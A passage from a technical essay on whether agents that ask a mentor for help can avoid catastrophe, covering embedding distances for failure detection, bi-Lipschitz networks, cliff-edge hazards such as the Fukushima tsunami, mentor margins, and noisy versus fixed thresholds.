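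*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent evaluation of learned bisimulation metrics, found that they did little even to filter out distractions, which is their intended purpose. The study compared five such methods and two simpler ones across 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC consistently did worst. DeepMDP, which trains the network to predict rewards and its own next embedding without any explicit metric, matched the best of the five once the researchers normalized its embeddings. On a task where a simulated walker has to run, DeepMDP with normalized embeddings scored 776 out of 1,000 and DBC scored 343. Networks trained on a metric alone filtered out less noise than networks trained to predict their next embedding, and combining the two training methods generally brought no improvement.

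Luo and colleagues measured noise filtering by comparing the distance between observations that differ only in noise with the distance between random observations. This is a good test for needless separation, but it can barely detect when an embedding merges a rare hazard with a safe state, because one fatal state in 100,000 hardly affects an average over random pairs.

### Which layer to measure

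In the robot study *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (September 2026) asked which distance best predicted failure. They used an existing network, another vision-language-action model, and recorded its embeddings of the images it had been trained on. They then measured each new camera image's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours among those embeddings. The tests covered two sets of simulated tasks and two real tasks, in which a pair of robot arms removed the lid of a pen or unplugged an ethernet cable.

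They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), which is the same measure as the AUC used above for out-of-distribution detectors. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. Here, an AUROC of 0.82 means that in about 82 of 100 random pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run gets the higher score.

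| Detector | Whole runs | Single moments |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, image features | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood under a generative model of the image features | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance, image features | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Variation among sampled movements | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours, features after the language model | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The first and third rows use the same embedding with different distances. Nearest neighbours probably did better because normal images form many separate clusters, which a distance from an average describes badly. The first and last rows use the same kind of distance at different layers. Most of the signal was gone after the image features passed through the language model. On one set of simulated tasks the AUROC was 0.31, so failures usually looked more normal than successes.

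An agent that has to ask before it acts needs the figures for single moments, which are much lower. Early in a run that later fails, the image often looks like one from a successful run. Even an AUROC of 0.82 is far from a guarantee. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC can catch about 74% of failures while raising false alarms on 26% of successes. With one failure per 1,000 runs, that is about 260 false alarms for each failure.

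Both faults of embeddings show up in the results. When the pen slipped out of a correct grip, the images hardly changed, and the AUROC for single moments was only 0.56. O'Mahoney and Havoutis also used the distance as a training signal, with greater distance counting as worse. Success at unplugging the cable rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 72% for a signal based only on success or failure. On the pen, the two signals were about equally good. Under changed lighting, the distance did slightly worse, possibly because it penalized harmless changes, but the difference was within the variation between training runs.

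### Text and the word "not"

Developers usually train text embeddings to place texts with similar subjects or meanings close together. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" have the same subject and differ by one word. If the training task mostly rewards matching subjects, it does little to separate these sentences, even though a penicillin prescription that is safe for the second patient may kill the first. Training on pairs of contradictory sentences would help separate them, so the size of the problem depends on the training data.

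Text distance can also miss failures unrelated to negation. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 660 runs in which a language model handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Many runs failed silently, with the agent stopping early and ending with a fluent, polite message. The researchers scored each run by its distance from successful runs. The AUROC was 0.55 when they measured distance with an embedding of the transcript, barely better than guessing, and 0.79 when they used the model's internal activations. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.72.

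The text embedding was also sensitive to an irrelevant factor, which language model wrote the customer's messages. With the agent's settings held fixed, its AUROC was 0.81 with one model and 0.55 with another. The internal activations scored 0.78 and 0.81, respectively. On failures with no visible error, even the activations reached only 0.62.

The activations came from the model's final layer, whereas in the robot study the features taken after the language model were among the worst. There is evidently no general rule about which layer to use. Designers have to test each embedding on known failures, and a test on ordinary failures provides little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

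### Networks that limit distortion

Some networks have a built-in limit on how much they can distort distances. A network f is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive numbers, K₁ and K₂, such that

K₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂·d(x, x′)

for all inputs x and x′, where d is a distance between inputs. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the embedding. The lower limit prevents collapse, because different inputs must get different embeddings.

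*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces the limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which restricts how much a layer can stretch distances. The paper found that batch normalization, a common component that rescales signals inside a network, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. Since the factors multiply from layer to layer, three such layers could allow a factor of 1,728.

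The evidence that bi-Lipschitz constraints improve detection is mixed. A network with directly adjustable sensitivity limits, from *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), was better at distinguishing small pictures of clothing from pictures of digits and letters. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones.

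The lower limit is useful for a guarantee because any hazard that satisfies local generalization with constant L for distances between inputs also satisfies it with constant L/K₁ for distances between embeddings. Training can't destroy this property, even if the training data contain no example of the hazard.

However, the constraint also preserves the faults of the input distance. In the pixel example, sunshine changed the picture of the street by 10 and a pedestrian changed it by 3. With K₁ = 0.5 and K₂ = 2, sunshine must move the embedding by at least 5 and the pedestrian can move it by at most 6, so training can barely reverse their order. For the pedestrian to move the embedding ten times as far as sunshine does, K₂ would have to be at least 33 times K₁, and limits that loose would let the network shrink the distance to some other hazard almost to zero. *On the Practicality of Deterministic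 Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable input distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for embedding distances that reflect differences in meaning, but engineers would have little need for the embedding if they could already measure those differences.

Bi-Lipschitz networks don't reduce the covering dimension of the data. If pictures vary in thousands of independent ways, so do their embeddings, and the agent still has to ask an enormous number of questions.

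The upper limit also prevents a network from handling a jump in the hazard by placing the two sides of the jump far apart in the embedding. Suppose the risk changes by 0.5 between two X-rays whose pictures are 0.01 apart. With K₂ = 2, their embeddings are at most 0.02 apart, so L must be at least 25. If the jump lies between pictures 0.0001 apart, L must be at least 2,500, and the required L grows without bound as the pictures get closer.

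## Hazards that begin at a threshold

A threshold hazard, or cliff-edge hazard, is one whose probability jumps when some quantity crosses a limit. The X-ray spot that becomes dangerous at 3 mm is an invented example, but such limits are common enough in engineering to have a standard term. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses "cliff edge effect" for cases where a small change in one parameter or input abruptly moves a facility into a severely abnormal condition.

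This definition covers very steep slopes as well as true jumps. They differ mathematically, because a steep slope has a large L and a jump has no finite L. In practice, a steep slope can be almost as bad, because the guarantee becomes informative only after a very long run.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant followed this pattern. According to *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks*, the plant had the necessary safety margins against earthquake shaking but a large cliff edge for tsunamis, with radiological consequences rising by several orders of magnitude beyond the tsunami it was designed for. The water rose above the ground floor of the turbine hall, and a large amount came in through a truck entrance.

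The plant's operator, TEPCO, later measured the marks the water left on the buildings. Its *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* puts the water level at about 14 to 15 m above a reference sea level, and the depth at about 4 to 5 m around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The ground there must therefore be about 10 m above the reference level, so water would have reached the doors of the main buildings at 11 m but not at 9 m.

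A tsunami of about the same height hit another Japanese plant, Onagawa, on the same day. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that the plant survived almost undamaged. An agent that compared the two plants by wave height alone would find them nearly identical. As with the braking car, a better coordinate is the margin left before the limit, which here is the height of the vital equipment above the water.

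### How jumps arise

Some jumps come from contact or breakage. A crane cable that holds 5 tonnes may snap at 5.1, and the load then falls all the way to the ground. Until the cable snaps, it only stretches a little more with each added kilogram, so measurements of the stretch would suggest a gradual hazard. (Differences between cables can blur the limit for someone who doesn't know which cable is in use.)

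Damage can jump when something gets past a barrier. According to the IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* (2025), design codes require a sea wall to be ductile, meaning that it bends before it breaks, so it can withstand considerably more pressure from water and debris than its designers planned for. But water that flows over the wall or washes away the soil underneath may cause a sudden jump in damage, known as a cliff edge effect. A single wave can therefore pose both a gradual hazard and a threshold hazard to the same wall. The IAEA recommends checking for cliff edges at the tsunami the plant was designed for and at larger ones. It also considers it prudent to have at least two independent barriers, such as a sea wall and watertight buildings.

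Rules and software can create jumps without any physical cause. Suppose a bank reviews every transfer above $10,000 by hand but sends smaller ones immediately and irreversibly. If an agent mistypes the account number, the bank will catch the mistake on a transfer of $10,001, but the money will be lost if the transfer is for $9,999. A permission that is either on or off causes less trouble, because encoding it as 0 or 1 puts the two cases a full unit apart. The bank's rule is harder to handle because it depends on an amount that varies almost continuously, and an agent that records only the amount sees two nearly identical transfers.

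A jump can also build up from individually smooth steps. Suppose a ball rolls along the crest of a ridge, with a meadow on the left and a precipice on the right, and each step increases its distance from the crest by 10%. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Two balls that start on opposite sides of the crest, each 0.01 mm from it, are then each about 14 cm from it and still moving apart.

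Lipschitz constants multiply in the same way. If the risk at the end of the 100 steps changes by 0.02 per metre, the risk as a function of the starting position can change by about 276 per metre. L is finite for any fixed number of steps, but as the number grows, the change in risk at the crest approaches a true jump. This assumes that nobody corrects the ball's course. An agent that nudges the ball back after every step prevents the growth, so the problem mainly concerns actions whose effects the agent cannot correct later.

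### From gradual risk to local generalization

This does not settle whether a threshold hazard breaks the guarantee for the mentor-based agent, because that guarantee assumes local generalization, which a hazard can satisfy without being Lipschitz. Local generalization takes a single situation and compares the action the mentor would take there with the action the mentor would take in a nearby situation, whereas Lipschitz continuity compares the same action in two situations.

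If the mentor is optimal, the first property implies the second, with 2L in place of L. Let μ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π the mentor's policy, and x and x′ two situations at distance d. Plaut and colleagues prove the implication in three steps.

1. μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, π(x′)) − Ld. The action is the same on both sides, so Lipschitz continuity limits the difference.
2. μ(x′, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, π(x)). An optimal mentor's action in x′ is at least as good there as any other.
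3. μ(x′, π(x)) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − Ld. This is Lipschitz continuity again, for the other action.

Together they give μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − 2Ld. Since the mentor is also optimal in x, the copied action can't do better than the mentor's own. The difference therefore lies between 0 and 2Ld, which is local generalization with constant 2L.

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose that as a spot grows, ignoring it becomes riskier by 0.02 per millimetre and operating becomes safer by 0.02 per millimetre. The two options are equally safe at 5 mm, where the mentor switches from ignoring to operating. At 5.5 mm, ignoring the spot is 0.01 worse than at 5 mm and operating is 0.01 better. An agent that ignores the 5.5 mm spot because the mentor ignored a 5 mm one therefore does 0.02 worse than if it had operated. This loss is 2L times the 0.5 mm between the cases, where L is 0.02 per millimetre.

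### A mentor who stops early

The converse is false, and a robot on a loading platform gives a counterexample. Let x be the robot's position in metres and let c be the last position from which it can safely drive forward. The action "forward" is always safe up to c and always fatal beyond it, while "stop" is safe everywhere. The mentor drives forward up to c − m and stops at every position after that, where m > 0 is the mentor's margin.

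The probability of avoiding catastrophe with "forward" drops from 1 to 0 at c, so it is not Lipschitz for any L. Local generalization nevertheless holds with L = 1/m:

- The mentor's own action is always safe, so the first term in the inequality, μ(x, π(x)), is always 1.
- The second term, μ(x, π(x′)), is 0 only if the copied action is "forward" and the robot is beyond c. The mentor drove forward at x′, so x′ is at most c − m, and the two positions are more than m apart. The left side of the inequality is then 1, and the right side, which is the distance divided by m, is greater than 1.
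- For every other pair of positions, the left side is 0.

Without a margin, no finite L satisfies the inequality. If the mentor drives forward right up to c, a robot one millimetre past c can copy an action from one millimetre away and fall, so L must be at least 1,000 per metre. For a robot one micrometre past c, L must be at least a million per metre, and this minimum grows without limit as the robot's distance past c shrinks.

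Both mentors are optimal because neither ever causes a catastrophe. Their safety records would be identical, and an engineer could not tell from any test of the mentors' own performance which one is safe to copy.

The same reasoning applies to the 3 mm spot. Suppose again that the probability of avoiding catastrophe drops by 0.5 when the radiologist ignores a spot larger than 3 mm. If the radiologist orders a biopsy for every spot over 2.5 mm, the margin is 0.5 mm, and local generalization holds with L equal to 0.5/0.5, or 1 per millimetre. This L is fifty times the 0.02 in the earlier example, but it is finite, even though the encoding treats size as a single dimension. Local generalization fails here only if the radiologist waits until 3 mm, where the risk jumps, to start ordering biopsies.

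The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the hazard or the number of dimensions. If copying an action from a situation less than m away never changes the risk, then any two situations where copying does change it are at least m apart. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so L = 1/m is large enough. If copying from less than m away raises the risk by at most L₀ times the distance, the larger of L₀ and 1/m is enough.

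Keeping a margin usually means giving something up. The robot never uses the last m metres of the platform, and the radiologist orders biopsies for some harmless spots. These losses do not count as regret under the guarantee, because regret is measured against the mentor, who has the same losses. Nuclear engineers accept a similar trade-off when they build on what the IAEA calls a dry site, where the equipment important to safety stands above the level of the design tsunami, with a further allowance for larger ones.

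### How small the radius must be

A finite L is enough for the theorem to hold, but the theorem's bound is misleading for a threshold hazard. The outcome on the platform depends on whether the familiarity radius ε exceeds the margin.

Suppose c is 1 m and m is 0.05 m, so the mentor drives forward only up to 0.95 m. The robot drives forward without asking only if the mentor did so at a stored position within ε of its own, so it can do this only up to 0.95 m + ε. If ε is 0.05 m or less, that position can't be past the 1 m limit, and the hazard adds nothing to the robot's risk, however often its learning algorithm proposes driving forward. If ε is 0.1 m, a stored case of the mentor driving forward at 0.93 m allows the robot to do the same at 1.02 m without asking, and it falls if its learning algorithm proposes driving forward there.

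So the robot is fully protected once ε ≤ m, but may not be protected at all when ε is larger. With the 2026 formula, ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), full protection requires a run of at least (1/m)^(n+1) steps.

| Dimension n | Steps for m = 0.2 | Steps for m = 0.05 | Steps for m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 125 | 8,000 | 10^6 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 6.4 × 10^7 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^14 | 10^22 |

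At one decision per second, 400 steps take less than seven minutes and 2 × 10^14 steps take about 6.5 million years. For a run of 10^13 steps in ten dimensions, the radius is still 0.066. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for such a run is about four mistakes, but any one of those mistakes could be fatal.

The theorem's bound reflects none of this. With a margin of 0.05, L is 20. In one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on total regret falls below 1 only after 20^4, or 160,000, steps, although the robot is already safe in a run of 400. In ten dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10^28 steps, although the robot is already safe in a run of about 2 × 10^14. The bound is so much larger because it allows for a loss of up to Lε at every mistake. With a radius ε of 0.025, that is a 50% chance of catastrophe at each mistake, while the actual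 chance is zero.

These step counts are the planned length of the run, so an agent that knows T at the outset uses the small radius from its first step. The standard method when T is unknown is the doubling trick, in which the agent works in phases, each planned to be twice as long as the last. With two dimensions and a margin of 0.05, phases of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 steps all have too large a radius. The agent would therefore spend its first 8,191 steps without full protection, and being more cautious later can't undo a fall in that period. Designers who use the trick should begin with a phase long enough to bring the radius below the margin.

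Anyone who knows the margin can set ε to m. The agent can't discover the margin alone, because a mentor who stops at 0.95 m leaves the same records whether the danger begins at 1 m or at 0.951 m.

### Learning where the mentor stops

The mentor on the platform follows a threshold policy, taking one action below a limit and another above it. Threshold policies have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always choose a position between the highest known "forward" and the lowest known "stop", where the learner has to guess. The guarantees described so far therefore cover threshold policies only if the situations are σ-smooth.

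For adversarial situations in one dimension, Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm in the 2025 paper:

1. Divide the line into short intervals of equal length.
2. Ask the mentor the first time a situation falls in an interval.
3. Copy that answer for later situations in the same interval.
4. After a set number of uses, split the interval in half and ask again in each half.

Copying causes mistakes only in an interval where the mentor changes action, and repeated splitting shortens that interval and reduces the regret from each mistake. If the line is one unit long and T is a million, one permitted setting gives intervals about 0.00003 long and splits each after about 32 uses. For a mentor with a single threshold and L equal to 20, total additive regret is then at most 0.08, with at most about 158,000 questions. With a margin of 0.05, the actual regret from this hazard is zero because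 every interval is far shorter than the margin. The algorithm still relies on local generalization, and unlike the main one, it needs direct access to the encoding. Plaut and colleagues present it to show that their setting allows some policy classes that standard online learning does not, rather than as a practical method.

### Actions with different effects

A margin is enough when the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2026 guarantee for agents that must also earn reward needs more. There, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization for the transitions between states:

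‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of next states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

This definition is very restrictive because any two actions the mentor switches between at neighbouring states must have nearly the same effects. If the mentor takes action a in state s and action b in state s′, a distance δ away, then the inequality requires the total variation distance between P(s, a) and P(s, b) to be at most Lδ, which approaches zero as δ does.

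Suppose that on the loading platform, "forward" moves the robot exactly 10 cm and "stop" leaves it where it is. The two distributions of its final position don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, even at 0.95 m, where both actions are safe. If positions can be arbitrarily close together, the condition fails for every L. A wider margin doesn't help, because the mentor still has to switch actions somewhere. Randomness helps only a little. If the final position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm for both actions, the distance is still 0.38.

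If positions lie on a 1 cm grid, different states are at least 0.01 m apart, so L = 100 satisfies the condition. But Lε is then below 1 only when ε is less than 0.01 m. At that radius the robot recognizes only positions where it has already asked, as it would under the discrete metric.

The condition is so demanding because the proof has to show that the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities. It takes an arbitrary set of next states for each step, treats landing in that set as avoiding catastrophe, and applies the bound on catastrophe. Since the set is arbitrary, a harmless difference of 10 cm counts as much as a fall from the platform.

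The earth mover's distance, which appears in bisimulation metrics, would be only 10 cm here. A proof based on it would need another assumption to rule out cases like the ball on the ridge, where a tiny difference in position grows until it determines the outcome.

The transition condition can hold where two actions come to have the same effect. For example, a mentor might switch from coasting to braking at a speed so low that the car's next speed differs by only 0.01 m/s between the two actions. If random variation in the next speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the total variation distance between the two distributions of next speed is about 0.04. For the condition to hold exactly, this distance would have to shrink to zero at the switch.

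Jumps in the reward itself don't do this damage. One version of the 2026 theorem makes no similarity assumption about reward, because a wrong action reduces immediate reward by at most one point and there are few wrong actions, about ten in a million steps in two dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. When the transition condition fails, the agent loses only the guarantee about reward. The guarantee about avoiding catastrophe depends only on the payoffs, so a robot whose radius is below the mentor's margin still doesn't fall.

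### Without local generalization

If local generalization also fails, no algorithm can give a general guarantee unless it keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate. Plaut and colleagues prove this with the construction described earlier, in which the mentor departs from the usual action only in one hidden interval between 0 and 1. The agent survives a step only if its action matches the mentor's. Each policy in the class takes one action inside a single interval and another outside it, so the VC dimension is only 2.

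Suppose the agent may ask g questions in T steps. The proof divides the line into f = √(gT) sections and picks the hidden one at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions in a million steps, f is about 31,600.

1. The agent never asks in the hidden section with a probability of at least 1 − g/f, or 97% in that example.
2. At least one situation falls in the hidden section with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−T/(16f)), or 86%. (This bound is very loose.)
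3. The agent has to act in the sections where it never asked. If it takes the usual action in all of them, it fails in the hidden one. If it takes the rare action in any of them, it survives only if that section happens to be the hidden one, and the chance of that is about 1 in 30,600.

Together, these bounds make catastrophe at least 83% likely. With the same 1,000 questions over 100 million steps, the probability is at least 99.7%. It approaches 100% for any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T.

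The theorem shows that every such algorithm fails on at least one hazard, but not necessarily on every hazard with a jump. The construction depends on a mentor who keeps no margin and takes the usual action right up to the edge of a section where it is fatal. If the mentor kept a margin of 0.05, every point where the mentor takes the usual action would be at least 0.05 from any point where it is fatal. The hidden section would then have to be at least 0.05 wide, and the probability that 1,000 questions at random points would all miss it is about 5 × 10^−23.

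## Whether a smooth probability of catastrophe hides the threshold

Local generalization limits how fast probabilities change, and a probability can change gradually even if the hazard behind it has a sharp threshold. A robot either falls off a platform or stays on it, but its chance of falling may rise smoothly as it nears the edge. The guarantee therefore seems able to hold despite the threshold, since engineers rarely know exactly where a threshold lies and often describe the risk near it with a smooth curve.

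Whether the rescue works depends on why the curve is smooth. If gusts of wind push the robot a different distance each time, the chance of catastrophe itself changes smoothly. But if the edge is in one fixed place that nobody has measured, the curve is smooth only because people don't know where the edge is, and the hazard still jumps there. Both cases can produce the same curve, but the chances of surviving a long run are very different.

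### Noise at every step

Suppose the robot on the loading platform drives forward to position x, and a random push e then shifts it slightly. It falls if x + e is beyond the limit c. If e follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is

μ(x, forward) = Φ((c − x)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The slope of Φ at any point is the height of the bell curve there. That height is greatest at z = 0, where it is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Since z changes by 1/σ for each unit of x, the payoff never changes faster than 0.4/σ per unit of distance.

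With σ = 0.01 m, the Lipschitz constant L is therefore about 40 per metre. The robot's chance of staying on the platform falls from 98% at 2 cm before the limit to 2% at 2 cm past it.

Other kinds of noise follow the same rule, with the peak of their probability density in place of 0.4/σ. But noise that takes only a few values does not smooth the hazard. If the push is 0 or 1 cm with equal probability, the payoff falls in two jumps of 0.5.

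For an optimal mentor, the local generalization constant is at most 2L, which is 80 here, and some hazards reach this limit. Suppose a valve must be open below a pressure c and shut above it, and either mistake destroys the plant. With random disturbances to the pressure x, "open" is safe with probability Φ((c − x)/σ) and "shut" with probability Φ((x − c)/σ), so the best mentor switches at c. At a slightly higher pressure c + δ, copying "open" from just below c lowers the probability of safety by Φ(δ/σ) − Φ(−δ/σ) compared with choosing "shut". This is about 0.8δ/σ, or 80δ when σ is 0.01.

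The table gives the number of steps before Lε falls below 1, using this larger constant for L and the 2026 formula for the familiarity radius ε.

| σ | Constant (0.8/σ) | One dimension | Two dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 640,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^31 |

At one decision per second, the roughly 10^21 steps for σ = 0.01 in ten dimensions would take about 2,000 times the age of the universe. The noise makes the theorem's assumption true, but the bound becomes informative only when the radius shrinks to about the scale of the noise.

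Noise also creates a risk of falling before the limit. At 3 cm before the limit, with σ = 1 cm, the robot has a 0.13% chance of falling in one step but a 74% chance over 1,000 steps. It must stay about 5.6 cm back to have a 99% chance of surviving a million steps. A mentor's margin therefore has to be several times σ, plus the distance by which the agent may overshoot.

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, use this kind of smoothing for agents that learn from reward over repeated episodes. They point out that a discontinuous reward usually makes the value of a state discontinuous too, so they require only that the expected value after the next random move be Lipschitz. This condition is weaker because the noise in the move smooths the value.

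The leading term of Osband and Van Roy's regret bound multiplies this Lipschitz constant by the size of the noise. For a single jump of size 1, the constant is about 0.4/σ and the noise is σ, so the product is about 0.4 for any σ. Less noise makes the slope steeper but also makes the results of actions easier to learn. The mentor-based bound contains L with no factor to offset it. Osband and Van Roy's agent also starts again after each episode, so a fall is never permanent.

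### One fixed threshold in an unknown place

Now suppose there is no noise. The limit is fixed and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent at position 0.1 causes a catastrophe if the limit is below 0.1, so it has a 0.9 chance of surviving its first step. That chance would be the same if a new limit were drawn at every step, but the chance of surviving several steps would differ.

| Steps at 0.1 | Survival with a new limit at each step | Survival with one fixed limit |
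|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.9 |

If the limit is new at each step, every step carries a 10% risk, and the chance of surviving all 100 is 0.9^100. With a fixed limit, an agent that survives the first step must be below the limit, so the limit is above 0.1. Staying at 0.1 then carries no further risk, and only moving further is dangerous. Going on to 0.2 carries a risk of 0.1/0.9, or 11%.

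The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this contrast as one between state risk and step risk. According to the reference entry *state vs step risk*, a state risk accumulates with the time spent in a situation, as the risk of an asteroid impact does, while a step risk comes from moving to a new situation.

Measurement errors can create either pattern. Suppose a robot's rangefinder is wrong by about 1 cm. If the error varies randomly between readings, each approach to the edge carries a new risk of going over. If the error is always the same, an approach that succeeded once will succeed again at the same reading. Designers can distinguish the two by taking many readings from one spot. Random errors make the readings scatter, and averaging 100 of them reduces a typical error of 1 cm to 1 mm, but averaging doesn't reduce a constant error, which causes no scatter.

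### Conditioning on survival

The product of payoffs in the model by Plaut and colleagues gives the right survival probability for both hazards, because each payoff is conditional on survival so far. For the fixed limit, let M be the farthest position that the agent has safely reached. The conditional payoff at position x is 1 if x is at most M, and

(1 − x)/(1 − M)

if x is greater. An agent that stays at 0.1 for 100 steps has one payoff of 0.9 and 99 payoffs of 1, so the product is 0.9. An agent that moves from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 has payoffs of 0.9, 0.8/0.9, 0.7/0.8 and so on. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the product is 0.1, the chance that the limit is above 0.9.

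A designer who forgets to condition on survival reads a survival probability of 0.9 off the curve at every step and multiplies these together, which can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan stays at 0.1 for 100 steps, and the other visits 0.9 once and spends the remaining 99 steps at 0. Their correct survival probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Without conditioning, they come out as 0.00003 and 0.1, so the second plan appears more than 3,000 times as likely to avoid catastrophe.

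Treating a noisy hazard as a fixed limit is more dangerous than the reverse. A designer who makes this mistake assumes that surviving one step at a position proves the position is safe. If each step there has a 0.1 probability of catastrophe, the designer expects a 0.9 chance of surviving 100 steps, but the real chance is 0.00003.

Conditioning also changes the payoff's slope. Beyond M, the payoff falls by 1/(1 − M) per unit of distance, which is about 1.1 when M is 0.1, 10 when M is 0.9 and 100 when M is 0.99. Local generalization must hold with a single L for the whole run, so the L a designer needs depends on how far the agent will explore.

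### Earthquakes and fragility curves

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants face the same mixture of randomness and ignorance. They describe how easily a pump or a wall fails in an earthquake with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each level of shaking. The usual formula is

P(failure at acceleration a) = Φ(ln(a/A)/β).

Here A is the median capacity, the acceleration at which the probability of failure is 50%, and β sets how gradually the curve rises. According to GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, documentation for earthquake-risk software, this is the most widely used model in earthquake engineering.

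In its 2020 guidance, the IAEA splits β into β_r, which covers randomness such as differences between earthquakes, and β_u, which covers lack of knowledge about the true capacity. They combine as β = √(β_r² + β_u²). For one class of equipment that must still work after an earthquake, the IAEA puts the median capacity at 4.8 g (4.8 times gravitational acceleration) and β at 0.42. It estimates β_r at only 0.09, which leaves 0.41 for β_u, so lack of knowledge accounts for about 95% of the variance.

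The next table compares the combined curve with the curve that would remain if engineers learned that the median capacity was exactly 4.8 g.

| Acceleration | Probability of failure, β = 0.42 | Probability of failure, β = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 g | 1% | practically 0 |
| 3 g | 13% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 4 g | 33% | 2% |
| 4.8 g | 50% | 50% |
| 6 g | 70% | 99% |

The slope in the middle column is gentle mostly because of what engineers don't know, and the equipment's actual behaviour is much closer to a threshold. These figures leave out variation in how the building transmits the shaking, which engineers add separately. The direction of horizontal shaking alone typically adds a randomness of 0.18, so the full curve includes more real randomness than this table shows. The IAEA also notes that many of the inputs rest on expert judgement.

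The split between randomness and ignorance greatly affects the risk from repeated earthquakes, but not the risk from a single one. Suppose equipment has a 10% chance of failing in an earthquake of a certain size, and that shaking doesn't wear it out. If all the uncertainty were randomness that varied independently between earthquakes, the equipment would have a 0.00003 chance of surviving 100 of them. With the proportions above, the chance is about 0.78, because equipment that survives the first few probably has a high capacity.

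Nuclear plants install backup pumps so that the plant stays safe if one fails, but a single earthquake shakes them all. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two simplifying assumptions that analysts usually make. One is that identical components side by side all fail together, which is sometimes too cautious. The other is that different or separated components fail independently, which is sometimes not cautious enough.

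Budnitz and colleagues recommend separating the sources of uncertainty that components share from those that affect each one independently. Suppose two identical pumps have the fragility curve above, and an earthquake shakes them at 3 g. Each has a 13% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1.7%. If they share one unknown median capacity and only the randomness is independent, the chance is about 11%. The second pump then adds little protection, because any error in the engineers' estimate of the median capacity applies to both pumps.

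### Hazard rates and tipping points

Economists studying climate change and the collapse of fisheries had to choose between the same two models. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, call them the hazard-rate approach and the unknown-threshold approach. In both, a planner controls a quantity Q, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

In a hazard-rate model, the risk per unit of time, h(Q), depends only on the present level of Q. The probability of surviving until time t is

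p(t) = exp(−∫ h(Q(s)) ds),

where the integral runs from 0 to t. In an unknown-threshold model, it is

p(t) = 1 − F(highest level of Q so far),

where F(q) is the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below q. Time spent at a constant level keeps reducing the first probability but leaves the second unchanged, as in the two columns for the agent at 0.1.

Liski and Salanié stress that a hazard rate and an unknown threshold imply very different states of the world. With a hazard rate, the catastrophe is already on its way, and the planner can only delay it or soften its effects. With an unknown threshold and no delay, the planner has certainly avoided it so far. Over a range of levels, the best policy is then to stay at the current level, because going further risks crossing the threshold and retreating gives up benefits without making anyone safer.

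Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, put an unknown temperature threshold into a standard model of the climate and the economy. They treat every temperature between the highest so far, θ, and an upper limit, θ_max, as equally likely to be the threshold. If the temperature rises to θ′, the chance of crossing the threshold is

(θ′ − θ)/(θ_max − θ),

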